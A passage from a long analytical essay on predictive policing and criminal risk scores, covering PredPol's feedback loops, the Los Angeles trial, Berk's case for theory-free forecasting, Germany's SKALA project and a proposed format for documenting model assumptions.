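Chapman and colleagues got an inconclusive result when they used more realistic numbers, based on British police data for Hackney. They describe Hackney as part of Kent, but it is a London borough. With so few crimes per cell, the feedback loop was weaker, but recorded crime bore little relation to true crime and the model failed to settle. The same happened when they reduced the number of crimes in the other two datasets. They conclude that the model doesn't perform as advertised in places unlike those it came from. However, PredPol's developers had tested it in Kent, without giving the forecasts to officers. In Maidstone, the program's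 boxes contained 9.8% of the crimes that followed, compared with 6.8% for a police analyst's boxes. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%.

### Crimes that police find and crimes that victims report

The loop is most plausible for offences that police discover themselves. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's algorithm to drug crimes in Oakland, California, and compared its targets with estimates of drug use based on public health surveys. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that drug use was about equally common across racial groups, but the algorithm would have had police target black people at about twice the rate of white people. If officers then found more drug crime where they patrolled, the new records would reinforce the pattern. Lum did not blame the algorithm, which had learned the patterns in the data as intended.

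PredPol replied that it doesn't forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, as Mic reported in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Others objected that Lum and Isaac had used arrests, while PredPol uses crime reports. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights group where she worked, Lum answers that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But crime reports can also reflect selective enforcement, because drug reports often begin with an officer's search, while burglary reports usually begin with a victim's call.

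*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the loop by treating patrol decisions as draws from an urn containing balls for neighbourhoods A and B. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where the police go, then puts it back, adding another ball for that neighbourhood if the police find a crime there. If A has even slightly more crime than B, in the long run almost all the patrols go to A. The urn model has no near-repeat term, which is further evidence that the loop doesn't depend on one.

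Their remedy is to give less weight to crimes found in places where police were likely to be anyway. Suppose police go to A on 80% of days and to B on 20%. If they find a crime in A, they add a ball only 20% of the time, and if they find one in B, 80% of the time. The chance of going to A, finding a crime and adding a ball is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 times A's crime rate, and for B it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 times B's crime rate. The patrol pattern cancels out, leaving only the difference in crime. To use this remedy, a police department has to know which crimes its officers discovered and how likely those officers were to be there.

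### The Los Angeles trial

The developers' main evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the program and a police analyst separately chose 20 boxes per shift, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The maps looked the same, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds.

Mohler and colleagues report that patrols based on the program's maps reduced crime by 7.4%. They estimated that every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the program's boxes prevented about one crime. At the average of 31 minutes per box per day, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, out of about 58. Patrols based on the analysts' maps had an estimated effect less than half as large, which could have been due to chance.

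The random draw decided which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the boxes, where they went when they had time to spare. Officers have more calls to answer on days with a lot of crime, which leaves less time for the boxes. Crime would therefore tend to be lower on days with more box time even if the patrols prevented nothing. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), also acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the program reduced crime more than the analysts did.

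That second paper is the developers' reply to the concern about bias. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days with the program's maps and days with the analysts'. Arrests inside the program's boxes were about double those inside the analysts' boxes. But the program's boxes also contained more reported crime, and the number of arrests per crime was about the same or lower:

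| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, program's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

This is good evidence that switching from the analysts' maps to the program's didn't immediately change the racial pattern of arrests. Brantingham and colleagues accept that it can't show the pattern was fair to begin with. They also lacked data on stops and searches that didn't lead to arrest.

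In any case, the trial was a poor test for a feedback loop, because the program and the analysts took turns in the same divisions and used the same crime records. If patrols following Monday's map had led to extra records, both the program and the analysts could have used those records on Tuesday, so comparing the program's days with the analysts' days would not reveal the loop.

In Southwest, 4.7% of crime fell inside the program's boxes on days when officers didn't have its map, and 3.9% on days when they did. If patrols had greatly inflated the records of burglary and car crime, the share should have been higher on days with the map. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but it fits the developers' argument that victims report these crimes whether or not police are nearby.

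Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of data. They write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department uses the program for arrests or for offences that officers have discretion over. This concession is notable because Brantingham and Mohler were directors of PredPol at the time. The limit also means that the same equation could be fairly safe for burglary and harmful for drug crime, depending on how those crimes come to be recorded.

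### Use in 2025 and 2026

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020. According to Purves and colleagues, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021. PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

Other systems remain in use. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, includes among its examples of deployed systems a West Midlands Police model that predicts knife crime. In the US National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Elizabeth Joh says that police use of such technologies is growing. She expects departments to combine forecasts with licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and video analysis on platforms that private companies sell.

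Joh also describes how predictions can affect patrols in a way the equation doesn't include. An officer who has seen many forecasts for one part of town may keep returning there from memory after the program's boxes have moved elsewhere.

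## Whether every risk model rests on a theory

COMPAS came with six published theories of crime, and PredPol came with an equation from seismology that fit a seventh. Many risk models come with no stated theory. Their makers assemble a table of past cases, use a program to find whatever predicts the outcome, and check the forecasts on cases that the program hasn't seen. If the forecasts are good, it is hard to see what unstated theory such a model could rest on.

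Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has built forecasting tools for law enforcement, thinks a risk model does not need a theory. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement* (2021) that "accurate forecasting does not depend on subject-matter understanding."

### Models and algorithms

Berk uses "model" narrowly, to mean an explicit theory of how the world works, such as force = mass × acceleration. An algorithm is only a way of computing something, like the steps for balancing a chequebook. By these definitions, most risk "models" are algorithms.

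The same arithmetic can serve as either. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to past records:

later arrests = *a* + *b* × prior arrests + error

Treating the line as a model means assuming that arrests come about in a particular way: everyone starts from the amount *a*, each prior arrest adds *b*, and the rest is chance. If the true relationship is a curve, this assumption is false. Statisticians then call the model misspecified, and the usual tests of whether *b* differs from zero are no longer valid. The line can also be treated as an algorithm, in which case it is just the line that passes closest to the points. This use doesn't assume that the true relationship is straight, and the line may forecast well enough even if it is a curve.

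Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, conclude that it is misguided to call an algorithm right or wrong. In their view, an algorithm can only perform satisfactorily, unsatisfactorily, or somewhere in between. To decide what is satisfactory, Berk compares the algorithm with current practice, which in a court means a judge whose reasons are often hidden too.

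The random forest, one of the methods Berk favours, relies very little on theory. The program draws a random sample of past cases and builds a tree of yes-or-no questions to sort them, such as whether the person is under 23 or has more than two prior arrests. At each split, it considers a few randomly chosen facts and picks the question that best separates people whom police later rearrested from the rest. It builds perhaps 500 trees this way, each from a different sample, and forecasts the outcome that most of them predict. If 310 trees predict rearrest for a new defendant, the forecast is rearrest. No one decides in advance whether age matters, or whether it matters more for people with few arrests.

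Programs like this can pick up links that no criminologist has proposed, and a forecaster can use such a link without an explanation as long as it continues to hold. Kaufmann (2019) examined seven policing programs for *Who connects the dots?* and interviewed 11 developers, police staff and other experts. One developer's program had started using the phases of the moon. The developer knew of no research that would explain this and guessed that people may see more outside on bright nights, but added that using the moon's phases didn't mean that the moon explains crime.

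### How well models without a theory predict

The evidence on accuracy favors Berk's side. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of models that predicted six types of reoffending over two time spans, using records from Broward County, Florida, and from Kentucky. Several models that people can read predicted as well as black boxes and better than COMPAS or the Public Safety Assessment. Some were small enough to print as a scorecard, with points that a program had chosen by fitting them to the data.

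Berk finds no defensible grounds for calling any one method of forecasting where crime will happen the most accurate. Some of these methods start from a theory of crime and others don't, and every accuracy ranking depends on the setting and the data.

Elaborate machine learning sometimes does no better than ordinary regression either. Berk gives several reasons, one of which also limits what such comparisons can show about theories. Some prisoners are obviously dangerous and others obviously aren't, so almost any tool classifies them correctly. Tools differ mainly on the people in the middle, who have little effect on overall accuracy. Cut-offs also hide differences. If one tool gives a person a 95% chance of rearrest and another gives 55%, both classify that person as high risk when the cut-off is 50%.

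Berk makes this argument in defence of machine learning, but a defender of theory could use it too. A good theory of crime might also help mostly with unusual cases, or after something has changed, and a test on ordinary cases from the same courthouse would miss the benefit. That is a reason to run harder tests, but until someone does, there is little evidence that a theory of crime makes risk scores more accurate.

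### What critics count as a theory

Ugwudike (2021), in *AI audits for assessing design logics and building ethical systems*, argues that auditors who check only a system's data and accuracy miss a source of harm in its theoretical foundations. Ugwudike accepts that some predictive policing programs have no explicit theory of crime, but uses "theoretical foundations" to also include the developers' interpretation of the problem the system is meant to solve. Ugwudike argues that developers always have some belief about how the world is or should be, and that this belief affects which data they choose and how they process them.

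Under a definition this broad, every risk model necessarily rests on a theory. So does a police department's payroll software, since its programmers must have interpreted their task somehow. An auditor who learns that a random forest has a theoretical foundation in this sense still doesn't know what to check.

The questions Ugwudike suggests for auditors are more useful than the definition. One is what the developer believes causes crime. The maker of a random forest could honestly answer that the program doesn't depend on any such belief. Two others are what goal the developers will optimise the program for, and which groups are most exposed to criminalisation under the chosen definition of crime. These two apply to the random forest as much as to PredPol, because somebody had to give the program an outcome to predict and a measure of success.

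Ugwudike's main example is less convincing. It traces feedback loops in predictive policing partly to the near-repeat thesis, but the urn model of patrols showed that these loops can arise without that thesis.

The same goes for displacement, the other harm that Ugwudike discusses, in which patrols move crime to the next street or a later hour instead of preventing it. One study found that crime rose in the areas bordering a new foot-patrol zone, while others found that patrols benefited neighbouring areas. Most of this research is on ordinary hotspot policing, but any program that concentrates patrols could displace crime, whether its forecasts use the near-repeat thesis or the phase of the moon. A department that acts on the forecasts has to assume that patrols will prevent more crime than they displace, which is an assumption about how the forecasts are used, not about what causes crime.

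### Tools that assume different things about crime

Theories of crime make a difference in some programs. Ugwudike cites research that found "many styles of prediction" in policing, each with its own approach to crime. *Epistemologies of predictive policing* distinguishes mathematical social science, social physics and machine learning, and finds that the differences between them affect the range of things police can learn from a forecast.

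Egbert and Leese (2021), in *Criminal Futures*, describe the main methods in more detail, after three years of field research with police in Germany and Switzerland. Their descriptions make it possible to work out how each method would respond to a single burglary on a quiet street:

| Method | What it assumes about crime | Forecast for the street after the burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spots | Crime stays in much the same places | Hardly changes |
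| Near repeats | Successful burglars soon return to the area | Rises for a short time |
| Risk terrain | Surroundings such as crowds, bars and traffic make crime easier or harder | Stays the same unless the surroundings change |
| Fully data-driven | Patterns in past data will continue | Depends on what followed similar burglaries |

PRECOBS, a near-repeat program that German and Swiss police have used, assumes that only professionals commit a series of connected burglaries. It also assumes that a professional drills quietly through a window frame and takes jewellery, while an amateur smashes the glass or struggles off with a television. The program therefore has "trigger" criteria, which point to a professional, and "anti-trigger" criteria, which point to a one-off burglary. In 2016 a Swiss officer reviewing the program's alerts dismissed one because the burglary seemed to have more to do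 with relationship troubles.

If amateurs in some city also come back two days later, PRECOBS will miss their second burglaries, and its developers could find this out by counting them. Egbert and Leese report that most programs in use also rely on a theory to determine which pattern the algorithm looks for. Fully data-driven programs were the exception. The best known was HunchLab, an American program that used machine learning to find correlations in many kinds of data.

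The last row of the table is the difficult case for the view that all models have a theory. "Patterns in past data will continue" is an assumption, but it is hardly a theory of crime, since a program that forecasts umbrella sales needs it too.

In *The Devil in the Data* (2023), the philosopher Mel Andrews rejects the ideal of theory-free machine learning. Andrews argues that machine learning is computer-aided statistical modelling and depends on theory much as older kinds of modelling do. This is persuasive about the data that a program learns from. A column headed "violent offence" exists because legislators, police officers and database designers had ideas about what violence is and which incidents to record. However, the theory behind the column doesn't have to explain why people become violent, and Berk says forecasters can do without that kind of theory.

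### Theories, commitments and attitudes

One way to sort these claims is to ask whether a model's forecasts would change if its makers gave up a certain belief, or would be worse if that belief were false.

PRECOBS uses a stated theory, its picture of the professional burglar, that affects its predictions. Without it, burglaries with smashed windows would set off alerts. Stating a theory doesn't guarantee that it has any effect, though. COMPAS's theories, for example, mostly concern its need scales. Berk puts equations like PredPol's in a grey area between theory and algorithm.

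Other commitments change the predictions although nobody may have written them down. One concerns the cost of errors. A program that sorts defendants into "will reoffend" and "won't" can make two kinds of mistake, and it has to trade one against the other. Suppose *p* is a defendant's chance of committing a violent offence, and that missing a violent offender is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging the defendant is then the better choice when:

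*k* × *p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the cut-off is 50%. If missing an offender is three times as bad as the other mistake, the cut-off falls to 25%. A defendant with a 40% chance is low risk under the 50% cut-off and high risk under the 25% cut-off, even though the evidence about crime is the same.

Berk and Kuchibhotla point out that if nobody chooses the cost ratio, the algorithm in effect sets it, and the result may be far from what its users want. They leave the choice to the users. Choosing the ratio is a value judgement, not a theory, but a defendant who asks for the assumptions behind "high risk" would want to know about it.

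Their own method depends on another commitment, which they state openly. They had data on 300,000 offenders at arraignment, the hearing where a court presents the charges. To prevent racial unfairness, they trained the algorithm only on white offenders, then applied it to everyone. They also reweighted the data so that black offenders' records, including the number of prior arrests, resembled those of white offenders.

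The method is meant to give valid probabilities for individual forecasts, which requires that black and white people with the same recorded facts have the same chance of a new arrest. Berk and Kuchibhotla give the example of two men aged 26, one black and one white, each with a college degree and two prior arrests. They call the assumption of equal chances implausible for arrests after release. They make it anyway because they want forecasts for a world in which the criminal justice system treats both men fairly, and they accept that the forecast may understate the black man's chance of arrest in the actual world.

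One can defend training on white offenders as a matter of justice. But the reason for doing it is a belief that white offenders get preferential treatment, and if that belief were false, there would be nothing to correct. The algorithm therefore depends on a claim about its subject matter, though it supposedly needs no subject-matter theory. Berk and Kuchibhotla could reply that the claim is about courts and police, not about why people offend. That is true, and it shows how little of what matters in a risk score concerns the causes of offending.

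Berk makes a similar claim in the 2021 review when discussing whether arrest records exaggerate crime in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Berk argues that police there are often responding to calls and generally solve a smaller share of the crimes, so residents' records may understate what they have done. According to the invented scorecard's policing theory, the records overstate it. A judge who treats a forecast of rearrest as a sign of danger has to choose between these views.

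Finally, some beliefs don't affect the forecasts. One of Kaufmann's interviewees thought that computers might eventually outperform a skilled officer at strategic planning, while another expected only that police would make "a better guess". Both could have written the same program, so an auditor of its forecasts can ignore these beliefs, though they might matter to a police chief deciding whether to buy it.

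An attitude can become a commitment once somebody acts on it. Some developers told Kaufmann that data collection should be "greedy", and one suggested that the number of people buying headache medicine might be relevant to policing. He or she added that most countries don't record this, and probably shouldn't. If a program used that number, a change in how many people buy headache medicine could change where the police go.

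So a risk model doesn't need a theory of crime, but it always has commitments that affect its output. Berk would probably accept most of this but object to the label. In the 2021 review, Berk calls the algorithm "faultless" and blames most inaccuracy and unfairness on the input data and the decisions made afterward. Critics such as Ugwudike count the data and decisions as part of the system. This distinction matters more to a developer who has to fix the problem than to a defendant, who is affected by the data, the algorithm and the decision together.

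### Evidence that connects a model to its subject

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main limit on understanding is weak evidence that a model is connected to the thing it is about. Sullivan calls this problem link uncertainty. People often blame the model's complexity instead, as they do with random forests.

Two of Sullivan's examples are image classifiers of similar complexity. One detects skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already had plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease, so the classifier can add to what they know even if nobody can follow its calculations. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Researchers have no comparable evidence about what connects faces to sexual orientation. The classifier may be responding to grooming or to the way people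 pose, and nobody can work out which from its accuracy.

Moon phases have the same problem. If the developer showed that burglars work more on bright nights, the police could learn something from the forecast, for example about street lighting. Without that research, they can use the correlation but can't explain it. Anyone can add up the points on the invented scorecard, but it has this problem too, because it fits both the disposition theory and the policing theory.

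Berk could fairly answer that forecasters aren't trying to provide understanding. A forecast without understanding is enough for planning jail space, but not for a court that wants to reduce the risk.

A model that relies heavily on theory can also fall short in this respect. Specialists in Switzerland use a tool called FOTRES to assess offenders. They rate a person's underlying tendency to commit a certain kind of offence, how far treatment could change it, and how much the risk has fallen so far. These ratings depend on an account of why this particular person offends, which makes FOTRES very different from a random forest.

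In *Understanding Risk with FOTRES?* (2022), the philosopher Tim Räz asks whether the risk assessment tool FOTRES helps people understand risk, whether they understand the tool, and whether it is fair. Räz examines how well it predicts, whether it represents the causes of reoffending, whom it is valid for, and how intelligible it is. FOTRES does worse than COMPAS on some of these criteria, and neither tool is satisfactory on others. An expert's story about an offender needs its own evidence, even if it feels like understanding to everyone in the courtroom.

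### The same model in another place

Berk and Kuchibhotla do impose one strict condition on algorithms, which is that the cases must be independent and identically distributed (IID). Each case must be like a separate draw from the same urn, and the people the algorithm will score must come from that urn too. They warn that the assumption "cannot be satisfied by hand waving" and that a researcher has to argue for it from knowledge of how the data arose. The forecasts therefore depend on subject-matter knowledge about courts, police and records, although this knowledge isn't a theory of crime.

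Wang, Han and colleagues tested part of this assumption by moving models between Florida and Kentucky. The models tended to predict less well in the other place, and the researchers concluded that developers should train models separately for each location and update them over time. Some of Kaufmann's interviewees had reached the same view about policing software, because the data differ so much between cities. Berk mentions that risk-terrain forecasts that work in summer may do poorly in winter.

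This finding shows that even the most theory-free forecast depends on the kind of assumption Pennsylvania's developers made when they used data from four counties for the whole state. A random forest from Kentucky includes no explicit assumption about Florida, but its forecasts there will be wrong if people with the same recorded facts are more likely to be rearrested in one place than in the other.

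Berk could answer that the algorithm can be retrained on local data, which requires no theory. A large county can do that if it is willing to wait. If the outcome is measured over two years, the county's first usable records will be more than two years old when it gets them.

Small counties have a harder problem. Suppose a county has records of 100 people with 4 points on the invented scorecard, and police rearrested 55 of them. The usual margin of error for a rate *r* among *n* people is:

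1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

With *r* = 0.55 and *n* = 100, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be from 45% to 65%. With 25 people, the range is roughly 35% to 75%, which covers both "moderate" and "high" on many tools.

The county can get a more precise figure by pooling its records with those of other counties, but it has to decide which counties are similar enough. It should look for similar residents if arrests mainly reflect people's disposition to offend, but for similar patrols if arrests mainly reflect policing, even if the residents are quite different.

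## What the documentation would contain

The small county could choose its partners more sensibly if the scorecard came with a note of what its makers had assumed about arrests. The note would need more than the makers' reasons, since Clancey found that people can produce any number of rationales for the same rule. An assumption record is a document that lists each background assumption with the reasons for it, the evidence for it, and the ways it could be wrong.

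The table gives two completed entries for the scorecard. The scorecard, this record and its facts about the town are all invented for illustration.

| Field | Prior arrests measure offending | Past rearrest rates still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in plain words | An offence is about equally likely to lead to arrest wherever in town a person lives | Police will rearrest people scored today as often as they rearrested past people with the same total |
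| Where it enters the model | The points for prior arrests and early first arrest, and any reading of the 55% as a risk of offending | The table that turns totals into rates, and the cut-offs |
| Theory or study behind it | The disposition theory | No theory of crime, only the expectation that policing and sentencing stay much the same |
| Evidence for | None from this town | The rates were correct for the people in the original records |
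| Evidence against | In Oakland, police data on drug crime did not match survey estimates of drug use | Judges now send fewer people to prison |
| Main rival explanation | The policing theory: arrests show where police patrol | The rates reflect how police and judges acted in those years |
| What goes wrong if it is false | Someone with 4 points who moves across town keeps an estimate of 55% when the true rate may be 18% | If only a quarter of people with 4 points now go to prison, their true rate is 45% |
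| Observation that would count against it | Of 100 people with 4 points who move across town, police rearrest fewer than 45 within two years | Of the next 100 people with 4 points, police rearrest fewer than 45 or more than 65 within two years |
| Who is responsible | The card's makers, with the police data office | The court's research office |
| Last review | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The limits of 45 and 65 come from the margin of error for 100 people, about 10 percentage points either side of 55%. The true rate of 45% uses the earlier figures of 60% after prison and 40% on probation: 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%.

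The claims need separate entries because evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other. For example, if the card does well on new cases from the same town, that supports the claim about past rates but not the one about offending. In a report with a single "validation" heading, a judge could take this result as support for both.

A defence lawyer could use the entry "None from this town", even though it may look incomplete. The lawyer would learn that nobody has checked the claim locally, and the court would know which study to ask for.

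The documentation would state where each claim enters the model, to avoid a problem with COMPAS, whose published theories mostly concern scales that its risk formulas don't use. A claim doesn't belong in the record if the makers can't name a step or a use that depends on it. Which claims matter also depends on who is using the score. A county that uses the card only to plan jail space needs past rates to hold, but it can ignore the entry on offending.

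### A forecasting project that began from theory

Developers of risk models usually write down their theories after choosing the data, if at all. Police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tried starting with the theories when they developed SKALA, a system that forecasts burglaries by neighbourhood. The project began in February 2015 in Cologne and Duisburg and later expanded to four more police districts. The state criminal police office (LKA NRW) published its final report on the project, *Abschlussbericht Projekt SKALA*, in 2018.

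LKA NRW distrusted software that searches data for patterns without any prior theory, because such a search can't tell a cause from a coincidence. Its research team therefore began with the literature on burglary and derived hypotheses from it, including these:

| Theory | Burglaries should be more common where |
|---|---|
| Rational choice | burglars expect more valuable loot |
| Routine activity | fewer people are around to keep watch |
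| Crime pattern | transport links are better |
| Social disorganisation | residents are poorer and move more often |
| Broken windows | there is more visible disorder |
| Defensible space | more people share a residential building |
| Near repeats | a burglary has just happened close by |

The team added hypotheses from experienced police officers. One was that burglaries increase when the moon improves visibility, and another was that they increase when fog or rain reduces it.

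Several of the academic hypotheses conflict too. Rational choice theory predicts more burglary in rich areas, and social disorganisation theory predicts more in poor ones. LKA NRW acknowledges this and suggests that both could be right about different burglars, since a professional may look for jewellery while someone paying for drugs looks for an open window. It adds that the two effects could cancel out in the statistics. But then the hypotheses together fit burglary rising with income, falling with it, or being unrelated to it. To make them testable, the team would have needed a separate observation that could count against each, such as whether skilled break-ins are more common in rich areas.

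The team then looked for data. It had police records and bought commercial data on residents, buildings, income and transport, but it couldn't get many of the facts the hypotheses required. *Predictive Policing* (Egbert and Krasmann, 2019), a study of forecasting software in German-speaking countries, reports that the project kept only theories for which the police already had data or could get them. A theory could therefore be dropped without anyone having found evidence against it. For example, LKA NRW set aside newer versions of social disorganisation theory mainly because testing them would have required surveys.

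After removing facts that had little influence or largely duplicated others, the team kept eleven about each neighbourhood:

- households with children aged 5 or under
- households with three or more children
- households of single people or couples
- purchasing power
- rent
- households with a net income of €5,000 or more
- number of cars
- density of businesses
- distance to a main road
- an index of interest in holiday travel
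- foreign residents from Asia, Africa and the Middle East

LKA NRW warns that this selection is neither fixed nor generally valid. Households with three or more children had the most influence over the whole year, but high-income households had the most in winter and foreign residents had the most in summer. The ranking also varied greatly between police districts.

The ranking shows how much each fact helps to sort neighbourhoods, but not whether more of it goes with more burglary or less, so the eleven facts on the list are not confirmed hypotheses. The sorting was also only modestly accurate. The best model got 63% of neighbourhoods right when separating those with at least 23 burglaries in five years from those with fewer.

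The meaning of some of the facts is also unclear. LKA NRW bought the travel index, one of the most influential facts, and lists its method of calculation as unknown. The hypothesis closest to the count of foreign residents is that burglary increases with ethnic diversity, but a neighbourhood where everyone came from the same foreign country would have a high count and little diversity. Anyone filling in the rival explanation would also have to consider whether the count stands in for something else, such as cheap housing.

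A record of where each claim is used could have revealed an inconsistency. The team declined to write hypotheses about "trigger" crimes, the signs of a professional burglar that PRECOBS relies on, because it found too little theory or evidence behind them. Yet it built an additional model that scored each burglary for signs of a professional, based partly on the method of entry and what the burglar took.

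### What the tests of near repeats showed

Egbert and Krasmann report that near repeats was the most important theory for SKALA's forecasts. The team looked for clusters of burglaries within 300 metres and 14 days of each other, and scored neighbourhoods highest where a cluster was recent. It then tested the scores on records from 2014 to 2016. Each week it picked the 2% of neighbourhoods with the highest scores, and on average 19.5% of them had a burglary the following week.

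LKA NRW describes this as about ten times better than choosing neighbourhoods at random, which appears to be a mistake. It also reports that about 6.3% of neighbourhoods had a burglary in an average week, so a random choice should be right about 6.3% of the time. That makes the score about three times better. The picks also included 5.9% of all the neighbourhoods that had a burglary, compared with 2% for a random choice, which is again about three times better. Developers should therefore give the comparison figure and how they calculated it, along with the result, under "evidence for".

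The team compared the score with a plain count of each neighbourhood's past burglaries, which involves no theory of near repeats. The score performed better, but its lead shrank from 4.6 points to 1.1 when the team redrew the boundaries to make each neighbourhood more uniform. LKA NRW still preferred the score, partly because the count would have produced much the same forecast every week.

This preference makes sense if officers already know which places have the most burglaries and patrol them enough. Egbert and Krasmann found that some police forces avoid forecasting such places for that reason, and also because officers may lose faith in software that tells them what they already know. The choice of score therefore depends on an assumption about patrols, which the documentation should include along with the theories of burglary. A department could check that assumption against its patrol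 logs.

SKALA became permanent in 2019, according to *Predictive Policing* (Bode, 2020), a presentation by the former head of its research team. Polizei Bochum's *Further strengthening of data analysis to combat residential burglary in NRW* describes weekly forecasts that also cover commercial burglary and vehicle crime.

### How far existing formats go

Developers already have several standard ways to document data and models, and each would supply part of an assumption record. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018 and published a later version in 2021. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it. They also say whether they observed the data directly or inferred them from something else. The scorecard's makers could truthfully answer that police recorded every arrest directly, because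 the inference from arrests to offending comes later, when someone uses the data. A careful maker might still mention patrols in response to another question, about anything in the collection that could affect later uses.

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short descriptions of a finished model. They cover its makers, version, intended uses, performance for different groups, and caveats. The model-sharing site Hugging Face provides a template, and large AI companies publish much longer "system cards" for their models. A model card for the scorecard would list who is responsible for it and when they made it. It might also include the finding that the scorecard predicts rearrest equally well in both parts of town, which would be true and reassuring even if police patrolled one part far more heavily.

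Medicine has a more demanding format called TRIPOD+AI. This 2024 guideline for reporting studies of prediction models replaced a 2015 version and has 27 main items. Researchers must explain why they chose the outcome and report whether they assessed it the same way across social groups. This comes close to covering the claim about arrests, though a developer could answer that the same police database covered everyone. Researchers must also describe how they chose the initial predictors, but "we used everything available" is an acceptable answer.

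Engineers use assurance arguments to show that a system, such as railway signalling, is safe enough. They start from a main claim, break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. For the scorecard, the main claim might be that judges can safely use it when deciding whom to release, and a smaller claim would be that higher totals go with more offending. This structure would make it hard to present a test of rearrest rates as evidence about offending. However, in a common notation for these arguments, an "assumption" is a statement that the engineers deliberately leave without support. The scorecard's makers could label the claim linking arrests to offending an assumption and offer no evidence for it.

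The last format, preregistration, is best suited to stating in advance what would count against a claim. Researchers in medicine and psychology publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results. In 2018 the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt proposed that developers of machine learning systems register their research designs too. Hildebrandt wanted to prevent p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another and reporting whichever happens to work.

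SKALA shows why a registered plan would be useful. The team tried other definitions of a near repeat, including 7 days and 500 metres, before settling on 14 days and 300 metres. It also set the dividing line of 23 burglaries after several trial runs. LKA NRW discloses both, and there may be nothing wrong with either choice, but a reader can't tell how much the result depends on them. With a registered plan, the reader could distinguish what the team expected from what it adjusted later.

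But a plan registered before development doesn't cover what happens once courts or police start using the model. The claim that past rates still hold might be true at launch but false three years later, so the record has fields for a responsible office and a review date. None of these formats requires developers to name the main rival explanation, so a team could complete all five for the scorecard without mentioning the policing theory.

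### Finding the assumptions

Developers have to notice an assumption before they can fill in an entry for it, and one way to notice is to review their choices. Harrison, Hanson and Ur argue in *Towards Supporting and Documenting Algorithmic Fairness in the Data Science Workflow* that developers should document why they chose one model over the alternatives, because existing tools mostly explain how a single model works.

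Harrison and colleagues use the dispute over COMPAS as an example. ProPublica objected that the tool had a higher false positive rate for black defendants, meaning it more often wrongly predicted that they would reoffend. Northpointe replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for black and white defendants. A model usually can't satisfy both standards of fairness. Harrison and colleagues point out that the public doesn't know which other models Northpointe considered or why it thought equal accuracy was the right standard. They also note that both sides compared defendants by race rather than, for example, income or disability, and so treated race as the comparison that mattered.

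Some of these choices are value judgements. For example, no observation could show that equal accuracy is the wrong kind of fairness. The documentation should list these choices as decisions, separately from claims that evidence could contradict. Other choices depend on facts. To find the assumptions behind them, developers can ask what would have to be true for each rejected option to have been better. Counting convictions instead of arrests would have been better for the scorecard if police often arrested people who had done nothing. By choosing arrests, the scorecard's makers assumed that such mistakes are rare enough to ignore, or at least spread evenly across town, though they may never have thought of this as an assumption.

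### Who would write the record

A model's makers know best where a claim enters the model, but they have little incentive to look for evidence against the claim, so it would make sense to divide the work. For the scorecard, the makers could state the claim and where it enters the model. A criminologist with no stake in the scorecard could write the rival explanation and the evidence against the claim. The court could describe what goes wrong if the claim is false, since it knows how its judges use the scores.

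SKALA's research team had some of this variety. Four of its seven permanent members had a background in criminology or sociology, and two in data science. They also consulted outside experts on the geography of crime and on cities. But they all worked on a project run by the office that would produce the forecasts, so they were not independent.

An assumption record for a three-item scorecard would presumably cost far less than SKALA, an entire forecasting project that lasted nearly three years and on which LKA NRW reports spending about €512,000. But a small county may not employ a criminologist to write it. Counties that use the same tool could share most of the text and add only their local evidence. That wouldn't help every county, because most of the correctional tools that Desmarais and Singh counted were each designed for a single jurisdiction.

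### Which assumptions to include

Nobody could list everything that has to be true for a model to work, and even a fairly systematic list soon becomes too long to use. SKALA's influence rankings differed between two seasons and across nine areas, so recording each of the eleven facts for every season and area would take 11 × 2 × 9 = 198 entries. A police chief would be unlikely to read them all and could easily miss the assumption about patrols.

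The documentation should include a claim if someone would decide differently were the claim false. Suppose a court treats anyone with an estimate of at least 50% as high risk. Under the policing theory, spreading patrols evenly lowers the true rate for people with 4 points from 55% to 39%, and the change in sentencing lowers it to 45%. Either change puts the rate below 50%, so the documentation should include both claims.

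The card's makers can leave out the assumption that people offend at a steady rate. The earlier calculations that linked offences to arrests relied on it, and people may in fact offend in bursts. But the makers got the 55% by counting past rearrests, so it doesn't depend on that assumption.

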